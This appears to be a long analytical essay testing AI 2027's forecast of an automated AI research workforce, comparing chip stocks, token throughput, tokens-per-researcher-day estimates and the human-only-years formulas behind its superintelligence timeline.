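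Dean's estimate of the world's stock was also close. He forecast 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google's roughly 5 million make up about 25% of the world total, which implies about 20 million. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dean forecast growth of 2.3-fold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027.

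If OpenAI's compute keeps growing three- to fourfold a year, the company would have between 6 and 8.3 million H100-equivalents by mid-February 2027, a range that includes Dean's 7 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at threefold. The starting point is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that decisions about whose compute to count could shift such estimates by 10 to 25%. Errors of that size would not change the outcome of an order-of-magnitude check.

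The assumed chip is more doubtful than the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that an H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip calculates, not how fast it loads data. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore run different numbers of copies. The nearest real counterpart to Dean's chip is Nvidia's GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 chips that together load 576 TB a second and hold 13.4 TB. By Dean's figures for the individual chips, a rack calculates as fast as 180 H100s, so it loads less than half as much data a second per H100-equivalent as the chip he assumes.

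Five racks load 2,880 TB a second, the same as four of Dean's chips, so they can run the same 300 copies. But the racks amount to 900 H100-equivalents rather than 400, so each copy takes 3 H100-equivalents rather than 1.3. At that rate, the 400,000 H100-equivalents in Dean's budget would run 133,000 copies. The next table applies the same rate to the companies' holdings at the end of 2025, as if all their chips were in GB200 racks.

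| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Copies that 6% would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 35,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 32,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 24,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 20,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 12,000 |

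Better hardware is narrowing this gap. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent now runs more agents. But Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July 2026, and Dean expected Rubin chips to be in wide use in 2027.

For late 2026, most of the available figures are plans in gigawatts of electrical power. The newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. At the compute per gigawatt that Epoch AI's estimate implies for Anthropic in 2025, 5 gigawatts would be about 4.3 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips would raise that somewhat. An OpenAI memo gave a lower figure for Anthropic, 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI's Latest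 Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*.

Announcements of computing capacity can include contracts that don't yet power any chips. OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, it had contracted 3 of the 10 within the previous 90 days, and a new contract may not supply power to a chip for a year or more. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total in 2025.

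### The share of compute for AI researchers

No company publishes the share of its compute it uses to run AI researchers, so Dean's 6% is still a guess. He expected the share to be 3% in 2025 and 4% in 2026, and to stop rising at 6% because running more researchers would leave too little compute for their experiments.

Dean expected the leading company to use 30% of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and development and running models for users. If customers continue to take half, the AI researchers and their experiments will have to share a smaller fraction of the compute than he assumed.

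Demand inside the companies is rising fast enough that the share could instead be higher. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If that use took 1% of the company's compute today, it would pass 6% in about three months, even after allowing for growth in the company's supply of chips. Such a trend can't last long, but it means that 6% could as easily be too low as too high. The share is also the only input that a company can change by decision, without waiting for more chips to be made.

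Token prices are another check on the workforce. Dean has the company spending $20 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2027, so 6% is $1.2 billion, which buys about 540 trillion tokens at $2.20 per million. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. At the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, that buys about 5 million output tokens and the accompanying input, which works out to $60 per million output tokens, 27 times Dean's implied cost. The true gap is smaller because the $60 includes Anthropic's profit and a large amount of input, but it is a further sign that Dean's calculation leaves out much of the cost of running an agent.

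### Comparing the workforce with world supply

Epoch AI also estimates how many tokens the world could generate. It supposes that Kimi K2.6 runs on all the GB200 racks and their successors, the GB300s, that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These racks make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Epoch AI expects these rates to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

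AI 2027's March workforce produces 80 million tokens a second. If each request has 25,000 tokens of input, this is little more than 1% of what those chips could supply at the end of 2025. If each has 128,000, it is 16%. That would be a large share for one project in one company, but it is not impossible, particularly after another year of growth.

However, the comparison depends heavily on the model. If the same racks ran Dean's 10 trillion parameters for every token, at 65% of their maximum and with 25,000 tokens of new input per 1,000 of output, they could produce only about 50 million tokens a second. At that rate, more than three million of Nvidia's best chips could not run the scenario's whole workforce.

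Model size, meaning the number of parameters used for each token, therefore affects the answer more than any other factor. Replacing Kimi with Dean's model cuts world supply more than a hundredfold, and lengthening the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts it fortyfold. Doubling the share of compute or replacing Dean's chip with a real one changes the number of copies by only about a factor of two, and the plausible range for the leading company's chips is narrower still. Companies keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so model size is also the factor outsiders know least about. Anyone arguing that there aren't enough chips for 200,000 copies has to show that the model will be very large and will have to read a great deal of new text, while anyone arguing that there are enough has to assume a sparse model that can reuse most of what it has read.

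## Converting copies and tokens into human researchers

Knowing how many copies of a model a company can run does not settle how many human researchers those copies could replace. Forecasters who want a headcount usually set the copies aside and count the text they produce:

researcher-equivalents = tokens generated per day / tokens per researcher-day

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher working full time. The number of researcher-equivalents is a company's total daily token output divided by the number of tokens a model generates to do one researcher's daily work. Because the calculation uses total output, it matters little whether the company runs many slow copies or fewer fast ones. The result depends heavily on the number of tokens per researcher per day, and published estimates of that number range from 50,000 to 8 million.

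### Epoch AI's digital workers

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI applied the method to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They estimated its daily output in two ways, from chips and from usage. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which they reckoned could perform 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate was 20 trillion, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that calls the model directly. They combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

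They first based the denominator on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that figure gives 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5, so they also used software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents and records how long people take to do the same work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such tasks would use 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

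The combined estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median corresponds to roughly 2.7 million tokens per working day.

The estimate covers only tasks that AI systems can already do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla say that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million employees, because people can do many things that current systems cannot, however much compute they use. The figure is best read as a measure of capacity. If GPT-5 could do a task, OpenAI had enough chips to do about 7 million person-days of it every day.

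An older approach divides a company's compute by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a guess, 10²⁵ operations a day would equal the compute of about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI describes a result of this size as around 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. The brain method assumes that AI software needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. The token method is the better guide to existing systems because it starts from what models use in practice.

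### The estimate for AI researchers

Chan and colleagues adapted the method to AI research in 2026. They put the number of tokens that OpenAI alone could generate at around 10¹³ a day and the cost of a researcher-day at 5 × 10⁵ tokens:

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

They allow for the number of tokens per researcher-day to be wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction. At 5 million tokens per researcher-day, the workforce is equivalent to 2 million human researchers, and at 50,000 it is equivalent to 200 million.

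Their central figure is nearly three times Epoch AI's, although they start with about half as many tokens. The whole difference comes from how many tokens they count as one day of human work, which is 500,000 instead of Epoch AI's 2.7 million.

Chan and colleagues take the figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day from a benchmark of AI research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in May 2025, so it is based on models more than a year older than the companies' current ones. It is also the average number of tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours, not the number a model would need to write to equal eight hours of a human expert's work. A model that wrote 500,000 tokens without making any progress would therefore count as one full researcher-day.

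The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computation to run as today's systems. Dean's model for 2027 uses up to 10 trillion parameters per token, while Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is 50 to 300 billion. If an expert-level system used 10 trillion, each token would take 33 to 200 times as much arithmetic, and the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to between 100,000 and 600,000. But a better model might need fewer tokens to finish a day's work, which would raise the estimate.

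Running all 20 million researchers would take every chip OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for its customers. Epoch AI assumed that these chips made up 44% of the company's compute. If OpenAI set aside 6% of its total compute for AI researchers, as Dean assumes, that would be about a seventh of these chips. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that share would support 2.7 million researchers.

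### Cached input and output

Neither estimate counts the text that a model reads. At each step of an agent's work, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) separates the tokens on a provider's bill into four kinds. Uncached input is text that the model processes at full price. Cache-creation tokens are input that the provider also stores for later steps, at a different price. Cache-read tokens are input that the provider retrieves from that store at a discount, and output tokens are what the model writes.

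Records from 2026 show that the mixture is lopsided. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), teams of about 88 agents, mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, re-examined published finance papers. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports the cost of one brain-imaging study of cocaine use disorder that a scientist worked on with an agent. *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can match the best published results from papers in Nature journals.

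| Work and model | Output tokens | All tokens, including cached input | Total per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finance paper, Claude Opus 5.5, median | 1.29 million | 126 million | 98 |
| One brain-imaging study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.89 million | 201 million | 226 |
| One NatureBench case, Claude Opus 4.7, mean | 0.18 million | 24.4 million | 136 |

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger imbalance at the software company JetBrains, where the median call to a coding agent sends about 400 times as many tokens as it receives.

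Dividing a number of output tokens by a tokens-per-worker figure that includes cached input gives a headcount that is far too low. One forum estimate puts eight hours of human work at 7 to 30 million tokens, based on what a research firm paid for its analysts' use of Claude Opus 4.7. Dividing the 10¹³ tokens above by 15 million, near the middle of that range, gives about 670,000 workers. But the 10¹³ tokens are all output, while the firm's agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, so 15 million tokens include only about 50,000 of output. Dividing by 50,000 instead gives 200 million workers. The mistake lowers the headcount by a factor of 300 and makes a result at the generous end of the range of estimates look sceptical.

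Counting only output tokens is also misleading, because reading input uses chips too. At the list prices in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, the brain-imaging study cost about $142, of which cache creation accounted for $75, cache reads for $54 and output for $13. If prices roughly follow costs, a company that used all its chips to run agents like this one could generate about a tenth as many output tokens as it could if the chips were used only to generate output. Epoch AI's usage figures come largely from ChatGPT conversations, which involve much less reading. In Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a typical conversation about code, mainly because of input. A company that generates 10¹³ tokens a day for chat users therefore could not generate as many with research agents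 on the same chips.

Few of these records include the time a human would need for the same work, so most can't be used to calculate how many tokens equal a researcher-day. If re-examining a finance paper replaced one day of an economist's time, a researcher-day would equal 1.29 million output tokens. If it replaced a month, or twenty working days, a researcher-day would equal about 65,000. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of multi-step research workflows that involve images as well as text, does report human time. Experts took 39 hours, or nearly five working days, to do the whole benchmark. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, used 57 million tokens, or about 12 million per working day, which is within the forum's range. However, the model failed many of the tasks, so this figure is the number of tokens it used to attempt a day's work, not to complete it.

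### Reconciling the estimates with AI 2027

The same division can be applied to AI 2027's workforce of 200,000 copies, which produces 80 million tokens a second, or 6.9 × 10¹² a day. At the central rate of Chan and colleagues, that output equals the work of 14 million researchers. AI 2027 equates it to 50,000 agents working at thirty times human speed, or 1.5 million at human speed.

The scenario's estimate is therefore more conservative by a factor of nine. Dividing 6.9 × 10¹² tokens by 1.5 million researchers gives an implied rate of 4.6 million tokens per researcher-day, just under Chan and colleagues' upper limit of 5 million.

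Much of the gap comes from working hours, because the figure of 1.5 million doesn't account for agents working around the clock. In 24 hours, an agent at thirty times human speed does 720 hours of human work, or 90 eight-hour days. The 50,000 agents then supply 4.5 million researcher-days per day, which implies 1.5 million tokens per researcher-day. Chan and colleagues count the same way, dividing the tokens from a full 24 hours by the tokens for an eight-hour day. On this basis, the two estimates differ by a factor of three. Allowing for the weekends humans take off would raise the scenario's figure by another 40%.

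Dividing 200,000 copies by four to get 50,000 agents can account for the rest. If each copy counted as an agent, the implied token count would fall to about 380,000, a little below Chan and colleagues' central estimate.

The following table converts the same 6.9 × 10¹² tokens at each of the prices mentioned so far.

| Basis for the price | Output tokens per researcher-day | Researcher-equivalents |
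|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, lower limit | 50,000 | 138 million |
| Epoch AI, speed of human thought | 240,000 | 29 million |
| Chan and colleagues, central | 500,000 | 14 million |
| AI 2027, with 24-hour working | 1.5 million | 4.5 million |
| AI 2027, speed and copies only | 4.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Chan and colleagues, upper limit | 5 million | 1.4 million |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 0.8–8 million | 0.9–8.6 million |

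The headcount in AI 2027 is compatible with what other forecasters assume about tokens. This is weak support, because the range of assumptions spans a factor of a hundred, and many headcounts would fit within it. The comparison does rule out the criticism that the scenario gets its large workforce by assuming a day of research takes unusually few tokens, because most of the other estimates in the table would give it more researchers.

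### Text speed and task speed

A headcount based on tokens treats generating text as equivalent to doing research. In *EpiBench*, the models finished between 1.5 and 5 times as fast as the experts, well below the 30 times in AI 2027. The median run in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* took 22 hours from start to finish, although its agents worked for only about 7 hours in total.

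*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a longer project, in which an agent spent ten weeks designing and testing neural networks. The agent was active for about 10% of that time, and the rest went on training runs or waiting in a queue for chips. An agent thirty times as fast would have finished in a little over nine weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of thirty leaves out waiting time, so it is consistent with this result.

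### Failed attempts

A company pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the failures are often longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares coding agents on bugs that require changes in several places. Failed repairs by Qwen Code used 38% more output tokens than successful ones, and failed repairs by Codex used 156% more. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures use 38% more tokens, it uses 2.4 times as many tokens per success as the successful attempt alone. If it succeeds one time in five, it uses 6.5 times as many. Even these figures assume that it takes little effort to tell which attempts succeeded.

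Benchmarks can also exaggerate the price. METR (2026) notes that a common practice is to report a model's score at the point where extra spending no longer raises it much, which requires a generous budget. It also describes an alternative, fixing a target score and finding the lowest spending that reaches it. That minimum would be the better denominator here, since a company that wanted as many AI researchers as possible would try not to waste tokens.

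### Why there is no single exchange rate

Both Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues use one conversion rate between tokens and human work for every task, model and attempt. Bai and colleagues tested how well such a rate holds by running eight models from 2025 four times each on 500 software problems, for which experts had already estimated how long a professional developer would take. Problems with longer estimates used more tokens on average, but the correlation was modest (a Kendall coefficient of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Some runs used up to thirty times as many tokens as other runs on the same task.

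Current models differ from each other just as much. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on financial research, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 2.7 times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored less than half as well. GPT-6.1 Terra came second to Sol with half the tokens. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), which sets agents long tasks on computers, the average attempt took between 23 and 259 million input tokens depending on the model and the operating system, and the models that used the most tokens did not perform best. A company that switched models could therefore halve its token output without reducing the research labour it gets from them.

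The price of human-equivalent work also rises with the difficulty of the task. METR has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR's earlier tests suggest that agents do better on simple, cheap tasks and fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow. Spending ten times as many tokens on one hard problem therefore does not produce ten times as much human-equivalent work. Using a price taken from tasks of an hour or a day will tend to overstate the workforce available for research that takes months.

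The same pattern appears among people who use agents at work. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and found that in weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the company's code). Token use is therefore a poor measure of how much an engineer produces. The study does not show that the extra tokens were wasted, though, because the engineers chose how much to use the agents, and commits miss work such as planning and analysis.

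### Supervision and skill

People had to supervise the ten-week project on neural networks for one or two hours a day while the agent was active, and also step in at several points. At that rate, one person working eight hours could oversee four to eight agents. A company with 1,700 researchers, about the number implied in AI 2027, could oversee at most 14,000 agents if its researchers did nothing else. The scenario has 50,000, each doing thirty times as much work. More reliable agents would need less supervision, but we can't tell how much less from a token count.

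A count of human-researcher equivalents doesn't show how skilled those researchers are. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. The respondents were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland and were guessing, but if they are even roughly right, a workforce equivalent to a million of the best researchers would be far more productive than one equivalent to a million median researchers.

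Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. How far numbers can make up for ability depends on the task. Suppose that each of 500 researchers has a 1% chance of finding a certain idea. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Somebody still has to recognise it among the 500 proposals, which may take as much skill as having it. Copies of one model are also not independent, and if none of them can see why an idea is promising, running more will not help. Kokotajlo and Lifland worry that the copies would share blind spots that a varied human staff would not, and they guess that this could cut the pace of research by anything from 5% to about 70%.

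Separating judgment from coding would show more clearly what kind of researcher a day's tokens are equivalent to. *TasteVal* (2026) is designed to do this. One AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while another writes and runs the code. The first has 40 hours on a single H100 and five days to reach the best score it can, so it has to decide which experiments are worth the time.

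## Converting faster progress into years of research

The same number of researcher-years of labour can produce different numbers of human-only years of progress, though the two units are easy to confuse. If a company's ten researchers make one human-only year of progress annually, they make ten in ten years, using a hundred researcher-years of labour. A hundred researchers would supply the same labour in one year. If ten times the staff only triples the pace, because people get in each other's way, they would make three human-only years of progress.

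The difference is much larger in AI 2027. Its fictional company would have about 1,700 human researchers, so a million researcher-years at the same level of skill would produce about 590 years of progress at the human-only pace if adding researchers did not make each one less productive. In the scenario, a fully automated staff equivalent to 1.5 million people supplies a million researcher-years in eight months. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that such a staff would make software progress 25 times as fast as the humans alone. If that rate held, the eight months would bring only 17 years of progress at the human-only pace, each requiring about 60,000 researcher-years instead of 1,700.

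### How the authors estimated the gaps

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 4, 19 and 95 years are their estimates of how long humans alone would need to get from each of four milestones to the next. To estimate the first, they imagine a company that has built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research, and ask how long its staff would need to build a superhuman AI researcher. The number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed, and nobody may train a system with more computation than the superhuman coder took. The answer depends on what the superhuman coder lacks, and Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities.

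| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Human-only years (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Skills that new training exercises could teach with no more computation | 25% | 2 (1–4) |
| Skills that would take much more computation to teach, unless algorithms improve | 30% | About 5 (2–15) |
| Something that requires a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 (2–15) |

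They approximate the last three rows with a single distribution that has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. All the probabilities and durations in the table are judgments. The closest thing to evidence is the history of game-playing AI, in which researchers overcame several comparable obstacles within about a decade. When they use this estimate to work out the next gap, they put the estimate's 90th percentile at 20 years instead of 10.

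The 19 years come from a formula. By definition, the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the company's best researcher is twice the gap between the best and the median, measured in doublings of the value of their work. The authors assume that each doubling of cumulative research effort improves the AI's work by a fixed number of doublings. Improving the AI from the best researcher's level to superintelligence therefore takes twice as many doublings of effort as improving it from the median researcher's level to the best's.

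The formula needs two inputs. The authors put the effort that precedes an automated median researcher at 10 years of research at the 2025 level, which they call a quick estimate. For the step from the median to the best researcher they use 5 years. This is the earlier estimate of 4 years plus a small allowance, because an AI as good as the median researcher would probably arrive shortly before the superhuman coder. Cumulative effort then grows from 10 years to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. Twice as many doublings means a factor of 1.5², so the next step takes

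15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years.

If the step from median to best takes 10 years instead of 5, effort doubles from 10 to 20 and must then quadruple:

20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland work through both cases. The answer depends less on the figure of 10 years for prior effort. It would be 30 years with 5 years of prior effort and 14 years with 20.

The 95 years come from the same kind of formula with one more guess. Artificial superintelligence has to surpass the best people in each whole field, not just in one company, which the authors think requires a little less than another jump of the same size. It also has to do so at every cognitive task, which they count as half a jump. That makes about 1.25 jumps, which they raise to 1.5 to allow for changing returns to research. Effort has by then reached 33.75 years, and the previous jump multiplied it by 2.25, so this one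 takes

33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75, or about 80 years.

The published figure is 95 because it is the median of a simulation that varies both the 5 years and the 1.5 jumps. The median of such a simulation need not equal the result calculated from the median inputs.

All three gaps therefore rest largely on one judgment about how long it takes to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later account by the same team, describes the diminishing returns in the old forecast as "crudely estimated" from that first gap. Kokotajlo chose some of the parameters and Lifland chose others because they didn't have time for each to estimate everything, so the figures don't combine two independent opinions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says the estimates of human-only years are rougher than the multipliers.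 He thinks the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about those years.

### From human-only years to months

The simplest conversion is to divide the human-only research time by the speed multiplier. In the interview, Lifland explains that three years of human-only research would take three-fifths of a year at five times the human pace. This works only if both numbers are estimated for the same remaining problems. Near the limit of what better algorithms can achieve, an AI might be a million times as productive as human researchers and still make little progress. The estimates of human-only time are already meant to include this slowdown, so the multiplier only has to compare AI with humans at the same point in the research.

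With multipliers of 5, 25 and 250 at the start of the three gaps, division gives 0.8 + 0.76 + 0.38 = 1.94 years. But the multiplier rises as the AI improves, reaching 2,000 at artificial superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have it rise exponentially between milestones. Suppose a gap takes Y human-only years, and the multiplier is m1 at the start and m2 at the end. After y of those years it is

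m1 × (m2/m1)^(y/Y).

Each small piece of human-only time takes that much time divided by the current multiplier. Adding up all the pieces gives

calendar time = Y × (1 − m1/m2) / (m1 × ln(m2/m1)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the first gap this is 4 × (1 − 5/25) / (5 × ln 5) = 3.2 / 8.05, or 0.40 years.

| Gap | Human-only years, median | 80% interval | Multiplier, start to end | Years by the formula | Published median, years |
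|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, after a 15% chance of 0 | 1.5–10 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3–380 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 2.4–1,000,000 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Under the formula, 118 years of human-only research take 0.86 years, or about ten months, at an average of 137 times the human pace. This is less than half the time that simple division gives, because the formula lets the multiplier rise within each gap.

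The published median for the first gap is below 0.40 calendar years because there is a 15% chance that the gap is zero. The 4 human-only years are the median of the other 85% of outcomes. Including the zeros lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years, which the formula converts to 0.34 calendar years. The 90th percentile is about 9.6 human-only years, or 0.96 calendar years, which is close to the published 0.95.

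These matches also suggest that "exponentially" means the multiplier rises exponentially with the research completed. If it rose exponentially over calendar time instead, the 19-year gap would take 0.19 years, well below the published 0.3. The forecast gives an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 calendar years for that gap, but by the same conversion, 380 human-only years become only 5.9. Since the published dates for the superintelligent AI researcher run to 2034, the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6.

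The authors' median for the whole transition is thirteen months, from March 2027 to artificial superintelligence in April 2028, rather than ten. Each gap has a long tail of slow outcomes, and the median of a sum of such quantities is usually greater than the sum of their medians. Lifland gives a similar example from his later forecasts. His median dates for full coding automation and for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years.

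Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch also estimated some of these quantities. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the first gap, nearly twice the authors' figure. Three of them estimated the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, assuming the first exists in 2027. They gave 11.5 human-only years, fewer than the authors' 19, but expected the step to take a full year instead of 0.3. So they thought there was less research to do and that AI would speed it up much less, by about 12 times on average instead of about 63. A critic who shares their view should dispute the multipliers, and a critic who thinks superintelligence requires many more discoveries should dispute the gaps.

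### What drives the intervals

The upper end of the 80% interval grows from 10 years for the first gap to 380 years for the second and a million years for the third. Most of this growth comes from one uncertain input to the formula, the step from the median to the best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this step an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The table shows the results for different values in that interval, with the last jump kept at 1.5.

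| Median to best researcher, human-only years | Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | Calendar time for both gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | About 2 weeks |
| 5 | 19 | 80 | 5 months |
| 10 | 60 | 560 | 1.9 years |
| 25 | 394 | 18,000 | 36 years |

The results for inputs of 1 and 25 years almost exactly reproduce the published interval for the middle gap, 2.3 to 380 years, so uncertainty about this input is enough to explain the interval. Changing the input from 5 years to 10 more than quadruples the calendar time, and it is hard to choose between those two guesses on present evidence.

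Reaching a million years also depends on a second uncertain input, the size of the last jump relative to the previous one. The authors' 80% interval for it is 0.3 to 7.5. If the step from median to best takes 5 years, a last jump of 7.5 gives about 15,000 human-only years. If that step takes 15 years, a last jump of 5 gives 1.5 million. Both of these values are well inside their intervals. The authors say their upper figure is probably too high, though they think software progress could conceivably slow that much if nobody added computing power.

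FutureSearch's forecasters gave an upper figure of 27 human-only years for the middle gap, compared with 380 in the published interval, so not everyone who considers the question arrives at such a wide range. The width comes from assuming that research effort must grow by a constant factor for each step in ability, and applying that factor repeatedly. If an early estimate of the factor is too high, the error compounds.

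The calendar intervals are too narrow in one respect, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known. Halving all four would double the time for every gap. The simulation also omits growth in computing power, which would shorten the slowest outcomes most because they allow the most time for new chips to arrive. A scenario that quotes only the medians leaves out these limitations and the much larger uncertainty in the gaps.

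### Other measures of progress

Forecasters who avoid human-only years often compare the future with recent progress. In work that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, Davidson gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would fit three years of normal AI progress into one. He equated that much progress with a roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so halving the computation an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

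Davidson's three years can't be compared directly with the 118 years, because they are years of normal progress, which includes growth in computing power. If software accounts for half of normal progress, three years of normal progress would equal six years of software progress at its usual rate. That would be more than six human-only years, because recent progress came from a growing staff and a human-only year assumes a fixed one. After full automation in AI 2027, the medians imply 114 human-only years in less than six months. The two forecasts therefore differ greatly, but by less than a comparison of 114 with 3 suggests.

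They may also differ less in capability than in years. In the authors' formula, ability depends on doublings of cumulative effort, so later human-only years add less to it than earlier ones. The first year after the superhuman AI researcher raises cumulative effort from 15 years to 16, an increase of almost 7%. The last year before artificial superintelligence raises it from 128 to 129, an increase of less than 1%. All 114 years amount to about three doublings. Saying that AI did "a century of research" would therefore mislead a reader who imagines a hundred years like the last one.

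Measuring progress by efficiency gains avoids having to imagine what humans would have done. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that leading image-recognition algorithms needed one-eighteenth as much computing power in 2017 as in 2012 for the same results. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months, a figure anyone with the algorithms can check. However, this measure leaves out capability improvements, such as those that turned the language model GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, which Eth and Davidson point out are much harder to measure. The step to superintelligence consists mostly of such improvements.

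The AI 2027 team has stopped estimating the gaps in human-only years. AI Futures Project's newer model instead calculates how quickly AI improves at "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), based partly on how quickly AI systems have moved from ordinary to top human performance at other tasks. Its median transition from superhuman coder to superintelligence is slower than the old forecast's, but it gives a 38% chance that the transition is as fast as the old median. Lifland told AXRP that his median was two years and his 80th percentile about ten. He was counting from an easier milestone, an AI that can replace a company's human coders, whereas a superhuman coder must match thirty times as many coders working thirty times as fast.

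### Why the baseline becomes hard to define

A human-only year depends on a hypothetical company, so defining one requires deciding what that company may do. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow its researchers to use AI to generate training data or as the subject of an experiment, but not to choose, write or improve experiments. They acknowledge that such rules are inelegant. The line is hard to draw in practice because preparing training data is itself part of AI research.

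Their two estimates also treat the staff differently. The gaps assume a fixed number of researchers, while the definition of the multiplier lets the human staff and its computing power grow as they would have without automation. This difference hardly matters over ten months, but it would matter a great deal over the 95 human-only years of the last gap. If progress depended only on total labour, a staff that grew by 5% a year would do 95 years' worth of a fixed staff's work in about 35 years. Anyone who quotes the 95 years should therefore say that the figure assumes a company whose staff and computing power never grow.

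The baseline is already becoming hard to observe, because it excludes any AI system from after 2024. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP and worked at METR at the time, said METR could no longer really measure how much AI speeds people up, because nobody wanted to work without it. A company could still ask its staff to guess the speedup, but they would be comparing their work with conditions they no longer experience.

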